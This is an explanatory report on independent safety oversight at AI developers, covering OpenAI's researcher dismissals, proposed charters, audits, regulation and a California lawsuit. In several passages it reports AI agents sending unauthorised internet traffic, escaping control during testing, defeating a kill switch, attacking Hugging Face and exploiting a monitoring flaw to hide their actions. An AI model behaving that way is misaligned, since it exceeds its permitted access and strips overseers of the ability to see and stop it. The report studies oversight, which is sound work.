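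OpenAI's research leaders said the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The leaders also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that their dealings with outside evaluators were only part of the problem (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

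Neither side has shown enough evidence to settle the dispute. OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons. It also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, which makes it harder to see what she did wrong. But companies do have legitimate secrets, and an honest employee who uses an unapproved app with disappearing messages will find it hard to prove what they sent. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI said that using the messaging app Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

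Both explanations could also be partly true. Managers may let most people handle information loosely but enforce the rules against those who annoy them. Comparing the three with colleagues who used the same app but hadn't criticised the company would test this. OpenAI's investigators questioned other people too, but the company hasn't published what the investigators found or how it treated those people.

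In the summer, Glaese had wanted to make sure that outside groups couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. A research executive can reasonably want to protect trade secrets. But Glaese was also responsible for safety, which benefits from outside checks, so her two roles required her to weigh an outside inquiry's access against her own department's secrets.

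Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and write clear rules for contact with outsiders. OpenAI's research leaders, not the Safety and Security Committee, responded publicly and defended the dismissals. The committee has power over releases, but OpenAI has not announced that the committee can protect employees. Balesni had earlier spoken with a director but still lost his job.

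The dismissals can discourage other staff whatever the motive. An evaluator who can't tell which conversation got Korbak dismissed will probably avoid all such conversations, including useful ones. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep the September pause in place until OpenAI had independent oversight.

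One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it admitted METR as one of four embedded assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought they had less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks before, in April 2024. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever and appears not to have signed the letter calling for Altman's return. This record is consistent with safety staff leaking more than other employees, but also with OpenAI using leaks as a pretext to dismiss them.

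### David Robinson resigns

On October 3, two days after the Journal's report, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He criticized the company's habit of fixing problems after release, which he thought made regular failures inevitable. Those failures get worse as models become more capable. He didn't describe a release that he had tried and failed to stop.

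According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible. He also thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Like Leike, he was responsible for safety work but had no authority over the schedule. Robinson, unlike Leike, left just after OpenAI had made two of its most cautious decisions. He may have thought they came too late, or he may have decided to leave before OpenAI made them.

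OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, Mint reported in *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company had recently held back Astra, for example, but it did so after testing a finished model, and Robinson was asking it to take care earlier.

### Other explanations for the same events

Nearly all the evidence comes from people with something to defend, and most of the internal records that could confirm or contradict their accounts are secret. Each case also has a plausible explanation that has little to do with a conflict between safety and revenue.

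| Episode | Another explanation | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's return | Staff and investors doubted the board's competence | The full law firm review |
| Leike's resignation | Every research team was short of computing power | Allocations by team, before and after the promise |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | A lone pause really would have made things worse | Internal objections, and the trustees' advice |
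| Kim's dismissal | Poor performance or a quarrel with his manager | His reviews, and emails about his presentation |
| The shelved Astra | The model was too unreliable to sell | The committee's minutes and the sales forecasts |
| The three dismissals | Genuine breaches of confidentiality | The investigation file, and how OpenAI treated similar cases |

Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from a pause made before a public disaster than from one made after it. As an illustration with invented percentages, an observer might think a company is equally likely to be careful or merely self-protective. If 90% of careful companies and 70% of self-protective ones would pause after a disaster, seeing such a pause should raise the observer's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to only 56%. If 40% of careful companies and 5% of self-protective ones would pause before any disaster,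 an early pause should raise it to 89%. OpenAI's pauses came after public disasters.

Public clashes, like famous accidents, are an unrepresentative sample. If a head of safety quietly persuades a chief executive to delay a model, nobody resigns and no newspaper reports it, so counting known episodes can't show how often safety concerns prevail.

There is also no otherwise identical company with a different structure to compare OpenAI with. Executives dismissed the two employees' warnings while Johannes Heidecke was still a separate head of safety, and OpenAI shelved Astra after it had merged safety into research. The Hugging Face attack happened between those two decisions and changed what everyone at the company was afraid of, so the sequence is weak evidence for combining the roles. It is also unclear whether the employees' warnings ever reached Heidecke, or whether he could have stopped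 the tests if they had.

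## How could an AI developer make its safety oversight independent?

An AI developer's safety oversight is independent if the chief executive can't dismiss the head of safety, control their pay, deny them computing power or quietly overrule them. The developer needs rules against all four, because a chief executive who loses one of these powers can often get the same result with another. A head of safety with a secure job but no computing power can't test anything, and one with a veto but a bonus for each launch will rarely use the veto. Most boards could adopt nearly all of these rules in a single meeting. However, the rules depend on the board to uphold them, and some founders control their boards.

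### Appointment, dismissal and pay

The board, or a board committee with no executives, should have to approve the appointment and removal of the head of safety. This guards against what happened at OceanGate, which fired David Lochridge within days of his objecting to its submersible's hull. A chief executive could still push someone out by halving their staff or giving their duties to another department, so those changes should need the same approval. The charter, meaning the company's written rules for the post, could also keep any stop on a model's release in force after the person who ordered it has left, so that dismissing the head of safety would not help get the model released.

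Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that a chief risk officer should report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds that this officer should answer for how the company manages risk but not own any of the risks, a rule that an officer who runs a research department would break.

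The post also needs one named holder, because when several people share the duty to object, each can wait for another to do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, only 25% on whether it has an executive risk officer. G42's framework describes a governance board of four executives with related jobs, but no risk officer.

The head of safety's pay should not depend on revenue or launches. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to promotion, so that nobody who challenges a decision gains if it goes ahead. A bonus for avoiding accidents has the opposite fault, because it rewards too much caution. The paper compares it to judging surgeons by their death rates, which a surgeon can keep low by refusing the sickest patients. A fixed salary avoids both problems, and the board committee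 can assess how well the head of safety reasons instead of counting accidents or stops.

Shares are harder to deal with. Suppose a head of safety earns $500,000 a year and owns $20 million of company shares. If stopping a major release cut the share price by 10%, they would lose $2 million, or four years' salary. The developer could require a new head of safety to sell their shares on a schedule fixed in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of trading on secret test results, and then pay them only in cash. This would be expensive, because few senior people would give up shares that might make them rich without a very large salary. A cheaper option is to let them keep the shares but not sell until several years after leaving. They would then care less about the next launch and more about the company's long-term value, but they would still have no added reason to consider harm to people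 outside the company.

### Budget, computing power and access to results

A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of safety can still give them too few resources. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to Jan Leike's team, but by his account the team struggled to get it. The board should therefore set the safety department's budget and reserve it a share of the company's current computing power, not of the amount the company had when it made the promise. A monthly usage report to the board committee would show whether the department was getting its share.

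Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. If an AI developer's safety department had its own budget but had to borrow evaluators from the research department, it would still lack a separately managed team.

The head of safety also needs to see every test result, including those from abandoned or repeated tests. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. If each of three levels passed on 70% of the bad news, only 34% would reach the top. Software could bypass these levels by copying results to the safety department as soon as a test finishes.

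The head of safety should be able to order new tests and choose who runs them, not just see the results of tests the research department chose. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a developer may not test for some abilities.

The main objection to a separate department is that it will lose touch with research. Its staff may hear about a new training method months late, and good engineers may not want to join a team that only criticises. Keeping most safety engineers in the research teams reduces this problem if the overseers outside can follow those teams' meetings and records. Staff could also move between the department and the research teams, with a waiting period before they judge anything they helped build. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing most risk management before the final training run begins, when there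 is time to change the plans and no release deadline to meet. The overseers should therefore get involved at that stage. They will still know less than the people who build the model, and the developer has to accept some of that gap in return for their independence.

### Stopping a release and overruling a stop

Stop authority works best if it covers a short, published list of actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. They would give this authority to an independently funded team inside the company, but the same list would suit a head of safety. A short list also leaves decisions about prices, hiring and most products to the chief executive. The board committee should approve the thresholds, because someone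 could otherwise set them so high that no model ever reaches them.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a single national project whose board would get its authority from an act of Congress. A company could voluntarily adopt several of these rules. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme danger could trigger an initial halt through one designated contact. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present the board with a safety case showing why going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk.

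Only the board should be able to overrule a decision to stop a release, and it should have to give its reasons in writing before the release goes ahead. Without this rule, the chief executive can overrule the head of safety in a private conversation and later say that nobody objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. They would publish only a summary and keep the challengers' names confidential, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

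*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also recommends a simple majority for decisions that the board can reverse and a larger one for those it can't. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that it has published for anyone to download. A five-member committee might therefore need three votes to overrule a stop on a model that the company hosts and four for one that it plans to publish.

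The authority to stop an AI system is also useless if the shutdown mechanism fails. According to Tom's Hardware, David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI cited a recent incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to show that they have used or tested a stop under independent observation, or to admit that they haven't. A developer could hold a drill twice a year in which the head of safety orders a halt without warning and someone times how long it takes.

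Stopping a release causes delay, but a deadline for the committee's ruling can limit it. If the committee has to rule within seven days and the head of safety stops two of a developer's nine releases in a year, the developer will lose about two weeks in total, plus the time for any repairs. The stop should remain in force if the committee misses its deadline, because otherwise members could approve a release just by failing to meet. Slow checking is more likely to cause longer delays. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. They warn that neither number shows whether a model is safe. Comparing the two can show whether checking is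 falling behind, so that the company starts on a new model while questions about the last one remain open.

### A board that can judge, and a founder who controls it

Directors who don't understand the tests will probably side with whichever executive they trust more, usually the one who has made the company successful. At least two members of the committee should be able to question a test report themselves. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has members with the background to do this. The committee also needs money to hire its own specialists, because the head of safety can be wrong too.

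Some people object to giving directors so much power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn in a paper that leading AI companies let unelected directors override shareholders in pursuit of social missions (Governance Intelligence, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’*, 2026). Directors could use safety as an excuse for poor business decisions. Restricting their power to a narrow list of actions and requiring written reasons would make that harder, but investors would still sometimes lose money because a committee was too cautious, and they should know this before they invest.

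Oversight is much harder to make independent when a founder controls the board. A board can usually repeal its own rules at its next meeting, and a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who refuse. If the rules are in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, shareholders have to vote on any change, but this helps little if the founder can outvote all the others. The founder would have to give up some power permanently, for example by giving an independent trust a special share whose holder must agree to any change in the rules. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a related kind of share, though its main power is to elect directors.

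A founder who won't make safety oversight independent can at least make breaking the rules embarrassing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each developer publish a map of who holds each power, who can override them and who must be told of an override. If the company also promised 90 days' notice of any change to these arrangements, outsiders would know that something was wrong before the next big release. At Meta or Elon Musk's company, this may be the most that an internal arrangement can achieve.

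### Internal audit

The head of safety also needs checking, which is the internal auditors' job. According to Schuett, the risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the chief auditor tells them how far to trust that report. Directors need this help because most work part-time and depend on what executives choose to show them.

Auditors could compare what the company did with what its safety framework requires, and sit in on meetings where people argue over test results. Schuett worries that staff will follow the framework only superficially, because a pause is extremely costly and everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

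*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audit work into three levels. The questions in the table are examples.

| What the auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly the findings go out of date | How often to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the hacking tests reflect what it can do in real use? | Quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards | More than once a year where the risk is highest or after an incident |
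| The systems around it | Would the monitoring catch an agent that left its test environment? | More slowly | Yearly, or more often for controls that change fast |
| The company's decisions | Did anyone release a model over an objection without written reasons? | Slowest | Yearly |

A developer should do more than check decisions, even though checking is the cheapest of the three and disrupts the least work. Gomez and colleagues show why with the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had failed to fix.

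The usual yearly audit schedule is also slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. They suggest adding narrower reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. They also favour employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists as needed. If only employees do the audits, they can seem to be checking their own work, while an outside firm that does all the auditing needs access to the company's most sensitive secrets and may also be trying to sell it consulting services.

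There is little evidence that any of this works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk. He cites a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. This is weak support because an audit may make people feel safer without reducing the risk. He also notes that in other industries auditors often arrive too late or side with the managers they are meant to check, and that few people know both auditing and AI. A developer would probably have to train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

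Schuett wrote in 2023 that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team that assessed how they managed the risks of their models. The pressure to create one has grown since then. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for telling the board whether their risk management is adequate, though it doesn't require an internal audit team.

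### Protected channels for staff

An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may work for the person who wants to release it. Schuett suggests letting staff take such concerns to internal auditors, because they work inside the company but don't answer to management. The engineer can show the auditors confidential results without leaking them, and the auditors can take the matter to the board without naming the engineer.

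Secrecy alone won't protect someone on a team of five, where colleagues can easily guess who complained. Rosenbacke and colleagues say workers need something like the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which anyone can pull to stop the factory without being punished. An AI developer could require the board committee's approval before dismissing anyone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed that approval to dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026, if their earlier objections had counted as safety concerns. The company could still dismiss people for misconduct, but its executives would have to show the committee their evidence.

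The company should also write clear rules on contact with outsiders, as the three researchers asked, including what staff may share and which messaging apps they may use.

### One disputed release under two charters

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 10. Its safety framework allows the release only if the model, with its filters on, succeeds in no more than 5% of attempts to break into a test network. On day 1 the evaluators report 6 successes in 40 attempts, or 15%. The product team reasonably objects that the testers let the model work much faster than customers will be able to. The table shows what happens next in this invented case under two charters, one that makes the chief executive the head of safety and one that gives that role to someone else.

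| Day | The chief executive holds both roles | A separate head of safety can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluators send their result to the chief executive | The chief executive and the head of safety receive the result at the same time |
| 2 | The chief executive asks for a repeat of the test at customers' speeds | The head of safety stops the release in a one-page note that gives the reason and what would lift the stop; the chief executive and the board committee get copies |
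| 5 | The repeat gives 2 successes in 40, or 5% | A larger test at customers' speeds gives 17 successes in 200, or 8.5% |
| 6 | The chief executive approves the release | The chief executive asks the committee to overrule the stop, because rivals' models are as dangerous and each week of delay costs $40 million |
| 8 | The marketing team briefs customers | The committee hears both executives and its own outside specialist, then votes and writes down its reasons |
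| 10 | The company releases the model | The company releases the model if the committee overruled the stop; otherwise its engineers repair the filters |
| 60 | The directors read in a quarterly report that the model passed its tests | The committee checks whether its conditions, or the repairs, worked |

The chief executive who holds both roles may have acted in good faith. The objection was fair, and the model passed the repeat test. But 40 attempts are too few to settle the question. Even if the slower speed made no difference, two tests of that size would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Someone with no stake in the launch would be more likely to ask for a bigger test than someone eager to launch, who would probably accept the pass. The result of the larger test is much harder to dismiss, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed 17 or more times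 in 200 only about 2.5% of the time.

The larger test could also have favoured the product team. If it had given 6 successes in 200, the head of safety would have lifted the stop on day 5 and the company would have released the model on time.

The committee might also overrule the stop for good reasons. For example, it could accept that rivals' models already give criminals the same help and allow a release to 1,000 customers first. The head of safety would not have to sign anything and would keep their job.

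Suppose that six months later a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. If the chief executive held both roles, investigators would find a passed test and one signature. The failed test might be in an evaluator's files, if anyone kept it. If someone else was head of safety, they would find every test result, the stop, the chief executive's argument, and the directors' votes and reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have investigators judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so directors who answered the warning carefully could defend themselves even though the release turned out badly.

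If the chief executive also controlled the board, the committee would probably overrule the separate head of safety's order to stop, whatever the evidence. The order would then delay nothing, but there would still be a record of the warning and of who rejected it.

### A version for a small company

A developer with 12 employees can't fill a safety department, but it can divide the most important tasks among people it already has:

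- A director with technical knowledge who doesn't work at the company holds the stop authority, and only a vote of the other directors, with written reasons, can overrule it. The founder doesn't take part in that vote.
- An engineer who isn't working on the release repeats the most important tests and sends the results straight to that director.
- The founder writes down the limits for each test before anyone runs it.
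- Once a year, an outside specialist compares a few releases with the written limits and reports to the board.

This arrangement might take the director two days per release. It is weaker than a separate office because the engineer still works for the founder and will find it hard to be blunt, so the director should speak to the engineer alone before each release.

The company can build up its internal audit in stages. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British online bank, began with an outside firm doing all its internal audits in 2018, later split the work between outside auditors and its own staff, and did most of it itself by 2024. Schuett suggests that a research lab without an audit team give the task to at least one person. At a very small company, that person could be the director, unless the director also holds the stop authority and would be auditing their own decisions.

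### When the post is vacant

A head of safety can resign or fall ill the week before a launch. If the charter doesn't provide for this, the chief executive will probably take over the duties, combining the two roles by accident. The board should therefore choose a deputy in advance to take over the stop authority the same day. The deputy shouldn't be the chief executive or anyone who runs research or products. If the deputy is also unavailable, the chair of the board's safety committee can hold this authority for a few days, provided the chair isn't an executive.

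A deputy who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to please whoever will make the appointment. This is also why the board committee should make it, and why the deputy should have the same protection from dismissal as a permanent head. The length of the vacancy should be limited too. For example, after 90 days without a permanent head of safety, every release on the stop list could need the committee's approval, which would give the chief executive a reason to help fill the post quickly. Silicon Valley Bank had no such rule and went about eight months without a chief risk officer.

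A post is also easier to abolish when it is vacant, because nobody is there to defend it. Stan reported that OpenAI merged safety into research just as its head of safety was leaving. There may have been good reasons for the merger, but the person best placed to argue against it was about to go. A charter could forbid reorganising the safety department until the new head has been in the job for three months. The departing head should also meet the board committee without other executives present, to explain why they are leaving and which risks still worry them.

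## What can outside auditors, regulators and courts add?

However well a charter protects the head of safety, the company still pays both that person and the internal auditors. Outsiders can offer a judgement that doesn't depend on the company's money, and regulators and courts can force it to hand over records or change how it works. But as of December 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to forbid a chief executive from also being head of safety. The EU's code of practice discourages it at large developers. California lets developers assign the two jobs as they like but requires them to publish how they govern themselves. The outside evaluators now working with OpenAI were invited by the company.

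### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (the letters stand for general-purpose AI) sets out one way to do this. It divides responsibility much as the three lines model does:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks.
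- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work and carries out risk assessments.
- A chief auditor or someone similar tells the board whether all of this is adequate.

The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk. A chief executive is responsible for all of these, so couldn't hold the role. Mia Glaese couldn't hold it at OpenAI because she runs research, and Jared Kaplan couldn't hold it at Anthropic if he is still chief science officer.

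The rule is weaker than it sounds. A company that follows the whole scheme is presumed to have divided responsibility properly. One that combines the roles loses that presumption but can still argue that its own arrangement is suitable. A company could also name a junior executive as the monitor without changing who makes the real decisions. The code makes this a little harder by requiring the company to give whoever monitors risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

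The code requires small and medium-sized companies to have only one executive assigned to monitor risk, and it doesn't require this person to stay out of the core business. Under the EU's usual definition, such a company has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A laboratory with 200 employees, billions in funding and no products on sale could therefore qualify, if no larger company owned a big stake in it. Its founder could be both chief executive and the executive who monitors risk, and still follow the code.

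Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign in 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, access models and order recalls. It receives each signatory's report on a new model, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore act against a model already on the market, but it doesn't approve each release beforehand.

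### What American states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer's published framework must cover its internal governance practices, among other subjects, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* notes. A company could comply fully while stating there that its chief executive is also its head of safety. It would face more legal risk if it described a separate head of safety but quietly gave the chief executive the final say, because the law bans materially misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework.

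When large developers release a model, they must disclose whether outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the original text for five years, which gives investigators a chance to find out later what the company left out.

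SB 53 may be most useful to staff who are afraid to speak. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can sue if the company punishes them for a protected report. Once they make an initial case, the company must prove that it acted for another reason, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. A complaint about a chief executive who was also head of safety would therefore reach the directors without going through the chief executive.

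The protection covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with power over the matter, but not conversations with outside evaluators such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would probably have to rely on what they had said internally.

| Law or bill | In force in December 2026? | Effect on one person holding both roles |
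|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but signing the code is voluntary | A large signatory loses the presumption that it has divided responsibility properly |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Permits it, but the company has to publish its governance practices |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's law |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, its annual independent audits start in 2028 | An auditor could criticise the arrangement |
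| California SB 813 | No | As first written, would let state-approved private bodies certify models, which would help developers defend lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 | No | None directly; would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct |

Annual audits like those Illinois is considering could add a great deal, because California's law relies mostly on what companies say about themselves. Their value would depend largely on what the auditors measure. If a company's own framework makes the chief executive head of safety, an audit that only checks whether the company follows that framework won't fault it for combining the two jobs.

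Britain has no equivalent law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists gaps in British regulation, including independent verification of safety claims, legal powers to access models, a power to stop dangerous work, and protection for whistleblowers.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. They agreed that their companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A chief executive could keep all three promises and still be head of safety, though it would then be obvious whom the committee and the auditor should watch.

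Anthropic had gone further earlier that month, when Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. It is unclear which evaluators Anthropic has let in under the pledge, or on what terms. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports have a more secure role, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers.

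OpenAI named its four assessors on November 16 and linked the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz collected the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, subject to redaction |
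| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success | Unclear | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Unclear | General findings; it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

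OpenAI chose all four. It supplies computing power to at least two of them, but it is unclear who pays their staff. The known engagements are short, so OpenAI hardly needs a right to dismiss them because it can decline to arrange another. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the teams' individual members and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

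Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo's team that a research executive overruled a warning. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Nobody on the four teams can read Slack, where employees message each other, so they are unlikely to come across the dispute by accident. If Apollo hears about it, it can publish the account only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

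OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That is a fair answer for a first attempt, and it is reasonable to keep trade secrets from people who may later work for a competitor. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest to doing so, because it should include information on how test results influence release decisions.

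Even outsiders working under restrictions can find problems that insiders have missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose its redactions.

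More time would probably help outside investigators as much as more access would. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

### A standards body that the developers pay for

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could start by early 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would reportedly set benchmarks for the safety promises that the three companies have already made in public, and might test models itself. Those benchmarks would not cover the separation of chief executive and head of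 safety at a company that had never promised it.

The developers' planned authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund. US brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, whereas the developers' authority would reportedly operate independently of the government. If so, its industry would fund it, as with FINRA, but it would lack the legal powers that make FINRA hard for brokers to ignore. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

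Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger version in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says developers would fund the body, but independent members would hold most of its board seats. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before release in the United States. Amodei preferred a federal agency, modeled on the FAA, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Either body could stop a release that a chief executive had approved alone, which would matter more than who held which title. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

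A body like this also has a conflict of interest. Its founders could set rules that suit their own models and burden cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies form "a safety cartel", though he thinks many of their fears are genuine (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A majority of independent directors would reduce this danger only if the companies didn't choose them.

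### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits are slower than audits, but a court can order a company to produce documents and its executives to testify under oath. The public learned of Mira Murati's account of the skipped safety review only because Musk sued OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about this and so created a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but no court has ruled on any of these claims.

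OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Pennsylvania and 14 other states had already demanded more transparency from the company in August, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney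 General's office. If the case goes ahead, internal emails could show who saw the employees' warnings about monitoring and who decided to keep testing, but a settlement could keep most of that secret.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its systems, secure its test environments and give up any profits from the practices he complains of. News reports of the suit don't mention a demand to change who is in charge of safety. He also wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI, but California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, calculated on roughly that basis, against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing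 of pelvic mesh implants.

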